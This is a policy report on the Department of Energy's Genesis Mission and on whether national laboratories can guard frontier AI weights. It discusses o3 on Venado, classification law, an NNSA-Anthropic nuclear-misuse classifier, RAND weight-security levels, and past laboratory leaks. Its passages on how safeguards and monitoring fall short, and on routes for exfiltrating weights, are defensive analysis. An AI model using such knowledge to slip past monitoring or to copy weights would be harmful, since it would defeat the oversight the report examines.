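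The chemist can also connect an agent to the gateway. The Department of Energy's *OpenCode Setup Reference Card* (2026) explains how to do this with OpenCode, a program that reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's own computer. The model's replies pass through the gateway but the agent's actions don't, so DOE could have a full transcript of what the model wrote and still not know what the agent did with it. The gateway has a basic tool for building agents, but the American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* lists more advanced agent workflows, data discovery and model evaluations as "planned but not yet active".

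A catalog lists datasets, with the location of each and how to get it. Most of the data needs work before a model can learn from it. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that the mission would have to prepare it one scientific field at a time.

These steps establish that a user belongs to a DOE-funded project, but they don't check what the user wants to ask. If the chemist's project is about battery materials and she asks about nerve agents instead, the chosen model might refuse and a record of the question might exist, but the published procedure doesn't send the question to a human reviewer.

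### Plants at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge's plant laboratory is the best-documented example of the Platform at work. A conveyor carries up to 520 trays of plants past cameras day and night, producing hundreds of gigabytes of data a day. Analysis used to be the slow part. For a typical 40-day experiment, a scientist spent about two hours a day for six days turning pictures into measurements, and got the results only after the experiment ended.

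Rosendo, Souza and colleagues (2026) describe how they handed that work to AI in *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL*. OPAL is a DOE project to automate biology laboratories. They tested the system during a 40-day experiment on 360 plants of pennycress, a relative of mustard, grown with different amounts of nickel. DOE is interested in plants that tolerate metals, partly because of its work on critical minerals.

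Every hour, whether or not anyone has asked a question, the system's software sends new images to Frontier, Oak Ridge's supercomputer. A vision model marks which parts of each image are plant, and ordinary code turns those parts into measurements such as leaf area. The software then publishes the results to a shared data store.

The rest of the system answers questions. A biologist might ask which five plants had the largest leaves in April. An agent on the American Science Cloud sends the question through the gateway to a language model, which writes a short program to search the published data. The agent runs the program in a restricted environment and sends any error back to the model so it can try again. The biologist gets both the answer and the code. If the question needs images that nobody has analyzed yet, the agent draws up a plan, and after the biologist approves it, a second agent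 on Frontier carries it out.

Answering questions about published data took 3 to 10 seconds. A new analysis of eight plants took about five minutes, but the wait could reach two hours when other users had filled Frontier's queue.

The speed let the scientists act while the plants were still growing. On May 3, 2026, the agent found that five plants had lost more than 30% of their leaf area during the day, and it suggested a watering failure as the cause. Technicians watered the plants, and four of the five had recovered by late the next morning.

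Rosendo and colleagues estimate that the system measures about 100 times as many traits as the old method and cuts analysis time by a factor of about 600, which would reduce 12 hours to a little over a minute. Both figures come from one experiment, reported by the team that built the system. The paper includes no measure of accuracy, and one sample answer gives reason for caution. The agent described a plant grown with nickel as "well above the control plants" and took this as a sign of strong tolerance. But two plants in the same table had grown without nickel, and their leaf area was less than 3% smaller.

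The record-keeping is the most useful part for custody. A program called Flowcept logged the questions, the language model's replies, the code that ran and the exact version of the vision model, adding less than 1% to the running time. An investigator could use such a log to trace a suspicious result to the weights that produced it. As of September 2026, DOE was still making Flowcept and the shared data store standard parts of the Platform, so other projects did not get them automatically.

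### Whose models are they?

The plant experiment used two very different kinds of model, a vision model and a language model. Oak Ridge itself adapted the vision model, which is small and has a single task. It keeps the weights in the Platform's model catalog, and Frontier downloads them from there when it has no copy. The language model came through the gateway. Companies trained most, and perhaps all, of the models available there.

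The sample list on the July setup card includes OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon's Nova Pro 1, Mistral Large 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. DOE trained none of them. The list may be incomplete. Childers says DOE's own computing centers also run open models for the gateway.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The models from Meta and Mistral are open-weight, so a laboratory can keep a copy and run it without asking the company. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude, so gateway users receive only the models' answers.

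Argonne already runs models for other laboratories. Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) describes a service that uses the laboratory's own machines and does not rely on commercial clouds. Researchers at eight other laboratories can use it, including all three weapons laboratories. Users choose from a menu that shows whether each model is ready, starting up, waiting for a free machine or offline, as ALCF's *Inference Endpoints* explains. (ALCF is Argonne's supercomputing center.)

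DOE's own models are specialized. The models consortium's May presentation lists 16 early projects in fields such as fusion, the power grid, particle accelerators and quantum magnets. Argonne leads seven of them. Most are still research projects, and DOE says their main value was in helping to establish what the Platform needed to provide.

Before the Genesis Mission, Argonne began a more ambitious project, AuroraGPT, to train a general language model for science on its Aurora supercomputer. AuroraGPT is not among the 16 projects or on the July setup card. Argonne may still be developing it, but DOE does not seem to be relying on it.

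According to EconoTimes's December account, Gil expects the laboratories to adapt existing models with their own data and expertise, not to build leading models independently. He also estimates that about 75% of the text and data their staff process with AI will have to go through open models to keep costs down. These plans largely rule out a DOE attempt to own a frontier model for now.

The closest thing to a general DOE model is Genesis-Science-1, which the Department of Energy (2026) announced in August as the first of a series of open-weight models for science. According to *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, by Arcee AI, the small American company finds the computing power, prepares the data, trains the model and handles its release. DOE's scientists supply research materials, choose realistic tasks, design tests and check the results. The training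 will imitate the messy conditions of real research, such as aging Fortran code, half-finished simulations and conflicting logs.

Arcee gives good reasons for open weights. A laboratory can run an open-weight model inside its own network, keep the same version for years and continue using it if the company shuts down. But releasing the weights means giving up custody of them, because nobody can take them back.

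As a safeguard, DOE reviews scientific material before it goes into training. Reviewers can keep out a secret document, but they are less likely to foresee an ability that the model develops by combining thousands of harmless documents. Only tests of the finished model could reveal such an ability. DOE and Arcee both plan tests, but their announcements set no result that would stop the release. This may not matter if Genesis-Science-1 is much weaker than the companies' best models, but it would matter a great deal for a successor that was as good at chemistry as DOE hopes.

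### How much custody DOE has today

DOE stores the weights of its own specialist models and of the open models it runs. It should protect them from tampering, but theft is a minor worry because the open models are free to download and few people would want to steal a specialist model such as the one that measures pennycress. The companies still hold the weights of the closed models that people worry about most, so serving those models through the gateway doesn't test whether DOE could keep such weights safe.

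DOE also runs those specialist and open models, increasingly on machines it shares with companies. Its first new supercomputer for the mission, Lux, went into service at Oak Ridge within the year. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*, Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, calls Lux "a true co-investment" with the chipmaker AMD rather than an ordinary purchase. Argonne has similar partnerships with Nvidia and Oracle. Sharing the cost gets machines built quickly, but it also gives companies a stake in the hardware that would hold the weights. A custodian would therefore need to decide in advance which of the companies' employees could access that hardware.

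DOE has the most control over who may query the models. It approves accounts and projects and sets each project's allowance. But this limits only access through DOE, and a scientist it turns away can buy access to Claude or GPT directly from the company the same day.

Control over what may leave is the weakest of the controls. The gateway makes it possible to record answers, and Oak Ridge has shown that detailed logging takes almost no time, but a log helps only after an answer has left. That is adequate for leaf measurements, but more sensitive work will need stronger control. The Department of Energy's *Infrastructure Team Fact Sheet* promises a Platform that can operate in open, restricted and classified settings, with models and data secured at each level.

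Through the Genesis Mission, DOE has so far become good at arranging access to frontier models built by others, but the models it holds itself mostly need little protection. The clearest case of a laboratory holding a leading company's closed weights is still o3, which was running on Venado at Los Alamos three months before Trump signed the order.

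## How does a company's model run on a classified weapons computer?

Los Alamos could host o3 because the three weapons laboratories had spent decades running some of the world's largest computers in secret. They developed that skill after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons by exploding them.

### Computers in place of explosions

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the last under the Nevada desert in September 1992. Congress imposed a moratorium soon afterwards. The country had not resumed testing by April 2026, when Vox published *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, in which the journalist Joshua Keating described a visit to Los Alamos.

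The warheads stayed in service, and their plutonium and explosives went on aging. Each year the directors of the weapons laboratories must report whether the weapons are still safe and reliable. The stockpile stewardship program lets them do this without a nuclear test. Scientists take old warheads apart, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, simulate the rest on a computer, and check the simulations against records of the old tests.

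A simulation divides the weapon into small cells and calculates how pressure, temperature and radiation change in each cell from one instant to the next. Smaller cells give a better answer but require far more computation. Halving their width in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells, and the computer usually has to halve the time step too, so the work grows 16-fold.

In the mid-1990s, no computer could simulate a whole weapon in three dimensions in useful detail, so DOE started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative in 1995 and set a target of 100 trillion calculations a second by 2004. It reached that speed in 2005. The table gives the speeds of some of the laboratories' machines on the standard benchmark for ranking supercomputers.

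| Machine | Laboratory | Year | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1997 | 1.1 trillion |
| ASCI White | Livermore | 2000 | 4.9 trillion |
| Blue Gene/L | Livermore | 2005 | 281 trillion |
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 | 1.0 quadrillion |
| Sequoia | Livermore | 2012 | 16 quadrillion |
| Sierra | Livermore | 2018 | 95 quadrillion |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | 1.7 quintillion |

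Venado is smaller than El Capitan. Tom's Hardware gives its speed on this benchmark as 98.51 quadrillion calculations a second, about an eighteenth of El Capitan's, while Vox gives about 10 quintillion. Both figures can be right because the benchmark measures the kind of arithmetic weapons simulations need, which is accurate to about 16 digits. AI models can get by with two or three digits, and Venado's chips do far more of these rough calculations per second, so it can be a very good AI computer despite its middling speed on weapons simulations.

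### How the laboratories guard a computer

A scientist who wants to use one of the classified computers first needs a clearance. For most weapons work this is DOE's Q clearance, which follows an investigation of the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but access to any particular one also requires a job-related reason, which the government calls need-to-know. A Livermore physicist who studies aging plutonium, for example, has no job-related reason to read about the locks that prevent an unauthorized detonation.

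Much of what these scientists handle is Restricted Data, a category that Congress created for nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act defines it as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material used in them, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Restricted Data is secret without an official having to decide that it should be, unlike most other government secrets.

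The computers sit on air-gapped networks. At Los Alamos, Keating also saw a robotic system that fetches magnetic tapes holding data the laboratory considers too sensitive for an accessible network. Information enters a closed network much more easily than it leaves. Staff can bring in a software update on a drive they have checked, but a result can go out only after a trained reviewer has confirmed that it contains nothing secret.

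A new machine usually runs unclassified work first. During this period, the manufacturer's engineers can repair it without security clearances, and outside scientists can run demanding programs that expose its faults. Livermore used Sequoia this way for the machine's first months. The laboratory then moves the machine to classified work, and in practice it stays there, because staff can't send a drive that has held classified data back to the manufacturer.

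### What "born secret" would mean for an AI

People often describe Restricted Data as "born secret", since the law makes no exception for information that a private citizen works out alone. In 1979, the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a clearance, had pieced the article together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government argued that it was still Restricted Data.

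The judge agreed to a temporary ban in March. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would damage press freedom, but a mistaken refusal could contribute to a nuclear war. In September a Madison newspaper published a letter by an amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article that autumn. No appeals court had ruled, so nobody knows whether the doctrine would survive a full First Amendment challenge.

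Morland gathered scattered public facts and inferred the missing ones, and a language model might answer a question about bomb design in the same way. On a literal reading of the law, a correct answer could be Restricted Data even if the model had learned only from public text and was running on a company's own servers. It is much less clear whether the weights would count. They don't contain a readable design, but someone who had them could perhaps extract one.

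When a laboratory trains a model on Restricted Data, the weights can retain some of that data, so the laboratory has to treat the whole file as classified, even if most of the training text was public. Each answer is also potentially classified, so a reviewer has to check it. For example, an answer about how a metal corrodes may be harmless, or it may reveal which alloy a warhead contains.

Training on secrets also makes need-to-know hard to enforce, because a laboratory can't easily divide a set of weights the way it can lock separate cabinets. If the training data covered both plutonium and the locks on warheads, the Livermore physicist could ask about either. It is safer to skip this training and have ordinary software attach documents to each question, choosing only from those the user may read. The documents make the conversation secret but don't change the weights. However, the model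 never learns the subject in depth, because it sees only a few documents at a time.

### o3 arrives at Los Alamos

Los Alamos had been working with OpenAI since at least June 2024, when they announced a study of the risks of using generative AI in a working laboratory, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. On January 30, 2025, they announced the agreement to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, with Microsoft helping to deploy it. OpenAI presented the news at a Washington meeting with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration.

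OpenAI wrote mostly about disease, energy and basic physics. It said the nuclear work was meant to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), however, described the purpose as national security research and said Venado would move to a classified network. Staff had already presented Venado to reporters as a computer for both public and classified research, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024).

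Vox, the original source of the story about armed guards and locked briefcases, dates the delivery to May 2025 and Venado's move to the secure network to August. In its August 28 announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory said only that the move happened "earlier this year". If Vox has the order right, the weights arrived while Venado was still doing unclassified work, and the guards at that point were protecting OpenAI's property from theft rather than protecting nuclear secrets.

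Carrying the weights by hand was practical because even a very large model fits on a few drives. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights, each stored in one byte, would fill 500 gigabytes. Each of Venado's 2,560 main processors has 96 gigabytes of fast memory for AI work, so the model would have to be split among at least six processors, with more needed for the conversations in progress. Venado could run hundreds of copies at once.

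Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia type questions to the model at their desks, much as they would with any chatbot. But the model can't look anything up on the internet, and OpenAI's engineers can't remotely monitor how people use it.

Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said. Besides the work on aging plutonium, the laboratory lists guardrails against biological threats among Venado's uses. Teresa Robbins, then the acting head of NNSA, mentioned analyzing diagnostic data, planning experiments and improving how the laboratories run their facilities.

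Press accounts sometimes confuse the language model with the weapons simulations that run on the same computer. Grider's description of giving a simulated weapon a "disease" and then blowing it up 1,000 different ways is about the simulations. A language model is more likely to help by writing the simulation code, setting up the runs and reading the results. Its role could grow. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI might help find an explosive that doesn't go off when dropped, or weapon parts that are cheaper and safer to make.

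The move to the classified network cut off several open research projects, which according to Vox is a major reason Los Alamos is buying two new computers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in October that one of them, Mission, would replace Crossroads, a supercomputer that runs weapons simulations, and would do only classified work. The other, Vision, would build on Venado's success and be available for unclassified science, with AI abilities similar to Mission's.

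The Mission supercomputer has three parts, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026). Ranger is for the most complex weapons simulations. Starlight is for running frontier models and agents, and the laboratory scheduled its delivery for November 2026. Sandstone, due in September 2027, will handle simpler simulations and can also train models with more than 500 billion weights. The whole machine is to begin classified work in March 2028. The laboratory expects each of Mission's AI chips to have more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's, according to its *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). Los Alamos is therefore preparing to train large models on classified systems as well as to host models built by others.

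NNSA has also opened a second route, a cloud system set up with Amazon and announced in June 2026 (NNSA, 2026). It is the first cloud authorized to process secret Restricted Data from across NNSA's laboratories, plants and other sites, and it will house the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission. Scientists at three laboratories share Venado, which is located at one of them, while a cloud could bring the same tools to weapons plants and production engineers too. The cloud also gives a company a larger part in running the secret system, and NNSA will have to rely more on software to enforce need-to-know limits for each user.

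### Who can take the model back?

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their deal without explaining who owns the copy on Venado, who decides when to replace it, or whether OpenAI can demand its return. OpenAI almost certainly still legally owns the weights, since it was selling access to o3 to everyone else at the time, but it can do very little to a file on a computer it can't reach.

OpenAI can't update a model on a closed network over the internet, so the model will tend to fall behind unless someone keeps delivering new versions. That may explain why an April 2026 Vox article mentioned no model on Venado newer than o3. By July, DOE's unclassified gateway was offering GPT-5.3 Codex.

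OpenAI also can't switch the model off. If it objected to what the weapons laboratories were doing, it could withdraw its advisers, refuse to supply a successor or go to court. It probably couldn't get the drives back, because they have been attached to a classified system. At most, it could realistically ask the laboratory to destroy them, and it would then have to take the laboratory's word that it had done so or send someone with a clearance to watch.

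OpenAI took a different approach when it agreed in 2026 to supply the Pentagon. In a statement quoted in mitú's *The United States government is mad*, the company wrote that it would deploy its models through the cloud, keep cleared employees involved and "retain full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the filters and other safeguards around the model. A company that runs the safeguards can tighten them when it discovers a problem, whereas on Venado the laboratory would have to agree to the change and install it.

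The government can also force a withdrawal. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restrictions, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Claude was then available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson confirmed that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). Agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's technology, and DOE's gateway still listed a Claude model in July, within that period.

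The dispute later affected other secret users. DiMolfetta reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications, had lost access to one of Anthropic's models (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

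A copy on an air-gapped machine would keep working through a dispute like this, so hosting protects a laboratory if the company changes its mind. It does not protect against a presidential order to stop using the model, which Los Alamos would still have to obey. The laboratory is also left with an aging model if the relationship with the company ends badly.

### Weapons scientists as testers

Experts at the weapons laboratories also examine models that the public can use. In April 2024, NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret setting to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The government was therefore studying a company's model in a classified setting a year before the briefcases reached Los Alamos.

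Secrecy law makes this kind of test awkward. If a model describes part of a warhead correctly, NNSA's experts can't simply tell the company so, because that would confirm the secret to people who aren't cleared to know it. The company also can't share its customers' private conversations with a weapons agency.

Anthropic describes how the two sides got around this in 2025. After a year of testing, NNSA listed signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it. The staff used the list to build a classifier, a small AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email. They then generated artificial test questions, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked the labels and suggested corrections.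 FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test questions.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful questions and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Its only mistakes were the 5.2% of harmful questions it missed, so if a share *p* of the test questions was harmful, its overall error rate was 0.052 × *p*. Setting that equal to 3.8% gives *p* = 0.73. Nearly three quarters of the roughly 300 questions were therefore harmful, and only about 80 were harmless.

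The absence of false alarms among 80 questions is encouraging but weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would pass such a test almost half the time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful. A classifier with the published detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 95 of the harmful conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

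The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming questions and didn't know it was running. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

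Still, this is probably the best evidence that a weapons laboratory can contribute to AI safety without holding a model permanently. The experts used secret knowledge to build a safeguard that works on a public product, and Anthropic offered to share the approach with other companies. But the work depends on a voluntary partnership. Six months after Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported on the classifier, DOE was reviewing all its work with the company.

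### A few thousand users

Venado is a good precedent for guarding and running a model. The weapons laboratories already had a closed network and cleared operators, so they had o3 running for national security work only about seven months after announcing the agreement. They did not have to invent a new kind of institution for AI, and readers can judge whether their precautions are good enough by their record with other secrets.

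It is a much weaker precedent for sharing a leading scientific AI. The programs that simulate nuclear weapons serve a few thousand cleared people, nearly all of whom work for the government or its contractors. They can do most of their work without taking results off site. But almost every chemist, biologist and engineer could use such an AI, and most need to publish their findings, patent them or use them to treat patients.

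The review of outgoing results would be hard to scale. If 10,000 outside scientists each wanted to take away 20 answers a day, and a reviewer spent five minutes on each answer, the laboratory would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers, all with clearances and enough scientific knowledge to recognize a dangerous answer. It could use software for the easy cases, as Anthropic does, but then it would be relying on the same sort of filter that a company can run.

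Classification law also fits chemical and biological answers poorly. An answer about warhead design is Restricted Data wherever it appears, but a recipe for a nerve agent or a dangerous virus is not automatically classified. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, officials may classify such a recipe only if the government owns, produced or controls it, and they may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. They usually could not classify an answer from a company's server, but they might be able to classify the same answer from a model run by a laboratory. Moving the model to a laboratory could therefore make ordinary chemistry classifiable, and someone would have to decide which answers to classify.

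Los Alamos plans to avoid the difficulty by keeping weapons research on Mission and open science on Vision, which is sensible for a laboratory that does both. But a hazardous scientific AI fits neither machine as Los Alamos describes them, because its weights need protection close to Mission's while many of its users would qualify only for Vision. DOE has promised that the Platform will have a restricted setting between the open and classified ones. Laboratory custody would mostly depend on that setting, which Venado never had to provide.

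## How well have the laboratories kept secrets?

That restricted setting is worth building only if a laboratory would guard a model better than a company would. Insiders have taken classified data out of the laboratories more than once, and hackers have broken into DOE's ordinary office systems. Supporters tend to assume the laboratories would be more secure because they have armed guards, cleared staff and air gaps. The best evidence in the laboratories' favor is that there is no well-documented public case of outsiders hacking into a weapons laboratory's classified network.

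### Five levels of protection

The usual standard for judging how well a model's weights are protected comes from RAND (2024), which defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to a military takeover of the data center.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One measure it adds | Independent layers of security |
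|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login | No set number |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights on servers only, never on laptops | No set number |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but resists copying | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
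| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A completely isolated network | 8 |

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started to turn the top security level into something engineers could build in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from the AI companies. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, years to work, and methods far ahead of anything public.

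Their design puts the weights in an enclave, a group of machines in one building. The enclave sits within a larger air-gapped network, where most researchers would work without access to the weights. The weights would stay encrypted except inside the chips, so someone who controlled the rest of the computer or tapped its cables would see scrambled data. The enclave would run only software that staff had tested and signed. People with access would be interviewed and closely monitored, and would work in pairs. The building would follow the rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals.

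The enclave would also have a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Suppose a model fills 500 gigabytes and the only line out carries one megabit per second (both numbers are invented). Copying the file would take 46 days using the whole line, and more than 12 years if the thief used only 1% of it to avoid notice. The same line could carry about 40 answers of 3,000 characters each second, so the limit would hardly affect people who ask written questions. It would seriously hinder anyone training one model across several sites. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would do little good and a lot of harm to legitimate work.

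Even SL5 does not guarantee security. RAND's experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers.

In a later proposal published by the Institute for Progress, members of the RAND team called for a national sprint of two to three years to make SL5 possible. The White House would coordinate it. The National Security Agency would help AI companies audit their software, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund tamper-resistant hardware and develop ways to rewrite insecure code. Other agencies would develop screening for AI staff and map where AI hardware comes from. Every three months, government hackers would attack important AI systems to find weaknesses.

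The sprint's plan for buildings resembles laboratory custody. The Defense Department or DOE would begin with small prototypes that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and outside partners would help run them, as at the national laboratories.

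### How far away is SL5?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and Thiergart and colleagues are aiming to reach it in 2028 or 2029. Chips are one obstacle, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and makers of commercial chips generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. Chip designers need years to change that.

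*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which would be progress since 2024, when Belfield thought none of them had reached it. It also lists several lapses at Anthropic that spring. The company accidentally exposed the source code of one of its products, and an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was releasing only to selected organizations. Of the four custody jobs, Anthropic had failed at deciding who could query the model, a less serious failure than losing the weights.

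RAND counts one or perhaps two cases in which the weights of a leading model leaked permanently. The candidates are models from Meta and Mistral, both of which had shared copies outside the company. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody posted it online about a week later. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A laboratory that hosts a company's model is also an outside organization with a copy, so it would have to be much more careful than those recipients were.

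Nobody has published a security level rating for a laboratory. RAND's SL5 requires protection equivalent to that of top secret intelligence, and the weapons laboratories' classified networks already have many of the necessary protections. The laboratories are probably ahead of AI companies on staff vetting and building security, but not obviously on hardware, because they buy the same commercial chips. IFP's proposal states that no existing facility can make full use of a frontier model while defending it against the most capable states.

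### Secrets that insiders took

The closest precedent for stealing model weights is the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who worked on the codes that simulate nuclear weapons. Mostly in 1993 and 1994, Lee moved about 800 megabytes of codes and data from the classified network to an open one and copied them onto portable tapes. The air gap between the networks did little to stop him because he had legitimate access to both. Investigators never recovered seven of the tapes, which Lee said he had destroyed.

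Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts in December 1999 and held him in solitary confinement for nine months. They never showed that he had given the tapes to anyone. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information, and the judge apologized for his treatment. DOE shut down the classified computers at all three weapons laboratories for about two weeks in 1999 to make it harder to move files to open machines. Congress created NNSA the same year, partly in response to fears of Chinese espionage at the laboratories.

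In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff discovered that two hard drives were missing from a vault. The drives held weapons data for the emergency team that would disarm a stolen or improvised bomb. The laboratory took more than three weeks to tell DOE. The drives turned up in June behind a photocopier, in an area already searched. Investigators found no evidence of spying. DOE responded with stricter records of who entered vaults.

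Four years later, Los Alamos could not account for two classified disks during an inventory. The director halted nearly all work at the laboratory, and parts of it stayed closed for months, at an estimated cost of up to $370 million. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that staff had only made bar codes for them. No secret had been lost, but the laboratory couldn't confirm that for months. Los Alamos then cut its stock of portable disks and moved the rest into supervised libraries.

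The new controls did not prevent another breach in 2006. During a drug investigation, police found classified Los Alamos documents and a memory stick in the home of a subcontractor's employee who had been scanning old files. Government Technology reported that investigators blamed poor management by both the laboratory's old and new contractors. NNSA proposed a $3 million penalty against the University of California, the largest the Department of Energy had ever assessed.

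According to Truthout's *Nuclear Weapons Labs Hit With Sizable Fines for New Security Violations*, a Sandia employee gave talks between 2003 and 2011 that contained classified weapon design information, and some of the talks were open to the public. Investigators found 47 versions of the presentation, the earliest from 1997, on unsecured servers where foreign citizens could have opened them. Sandia's operator was fined $577,500, the Associated Press (2015) reported.

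In most of these cases it is unclear whether a foreign government got anything. The same carelessness with model weights could do more damage, because a thief needs only enough chips to run a stolen model. Making use of a stolen weapons code takes plutonium, a factory and people who understand the code.

Physical security failed in 2012 at Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at night and reached the building that stores the plant's highly enriched uranium, where they spray-painted the outer wall and splashed it with blood. An important camera had been broken for about six months, and guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The activists took nothing. NNSA cut the operator's fee by $12.2 million, and the guard company lost its contract. Y-12 is a production plant rather than a laboratory,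 but it belongs to the same agency and was supposed to be one of the best-defended places in the country.

Recent cases are smaller but suggest that the habits persist. The Department of Energy's (DOE) *Security Enforcement Documents* list cases of forbidden electronic devices in secure areas at all three weapons laboratories. In a letter to Livermore's director, DOE (2025) described three years of repeated incidents with cell phones, laptops and Bluetooth televisions. Signs and maps often misidentified the areas where people handled secrets, and the laboratory had dismissed one instructive incident as isolated. Livermore has since improved its electronic map and begun considering detectors. DOE chose not to take further action. Federal regulations limit its fines to $187,668 per violation (eCFR).

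The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) concerns classified information on unapproved computers at an NNSA laboratory in Santa Barbara. The department's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC* (2026) concerns a poorly protected classified desktop computer at the Texas plant that assembles warheads.

DOE has had a program against insider threats since 2014. *Nuclear Security* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that DOE had still not carried out seven required measures. DOE had split the program between two offices and had no dedicated budget for it at the contractor-run weapons sites. DOE reorganized the program in December 2024, and by May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations. One of the two still open concerns whether the program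 has enough people and money.

### Break-ins on the unclassified side

On July 18, 2025, hackers began exploiting a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to get into DOE's systems. A department spokesman confirmed that they had breached NNSA's network, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). The attackers hit at least 100 organizations. Salem (2025) reported in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* that, according to Microsoft, three Chinese groups had been exploiting SharePoint since as early as July 7, but this does not establish which of them, if any, breached NNSA.

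Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) quotes an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter as saying that the hackers were not known to have taken any sensitive or classified information. That is consistent with NNSA's classified networks being effectively separated from its office network.

Office networks are poorly maintained at some sites. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) covers 29 locations. At one, 58 of the 62 workstations tested had serious weaknesses because they ran software that its makers no longer supported. At another, inspectors found missing updates on 17 of 18 servers, compared with 10 of 15 the year before. DOE had carried out only 19 of 63 earlier recommendations, and the inspectors added 79 more. They also found some good practice, including one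 site with a top rating for its security planning.

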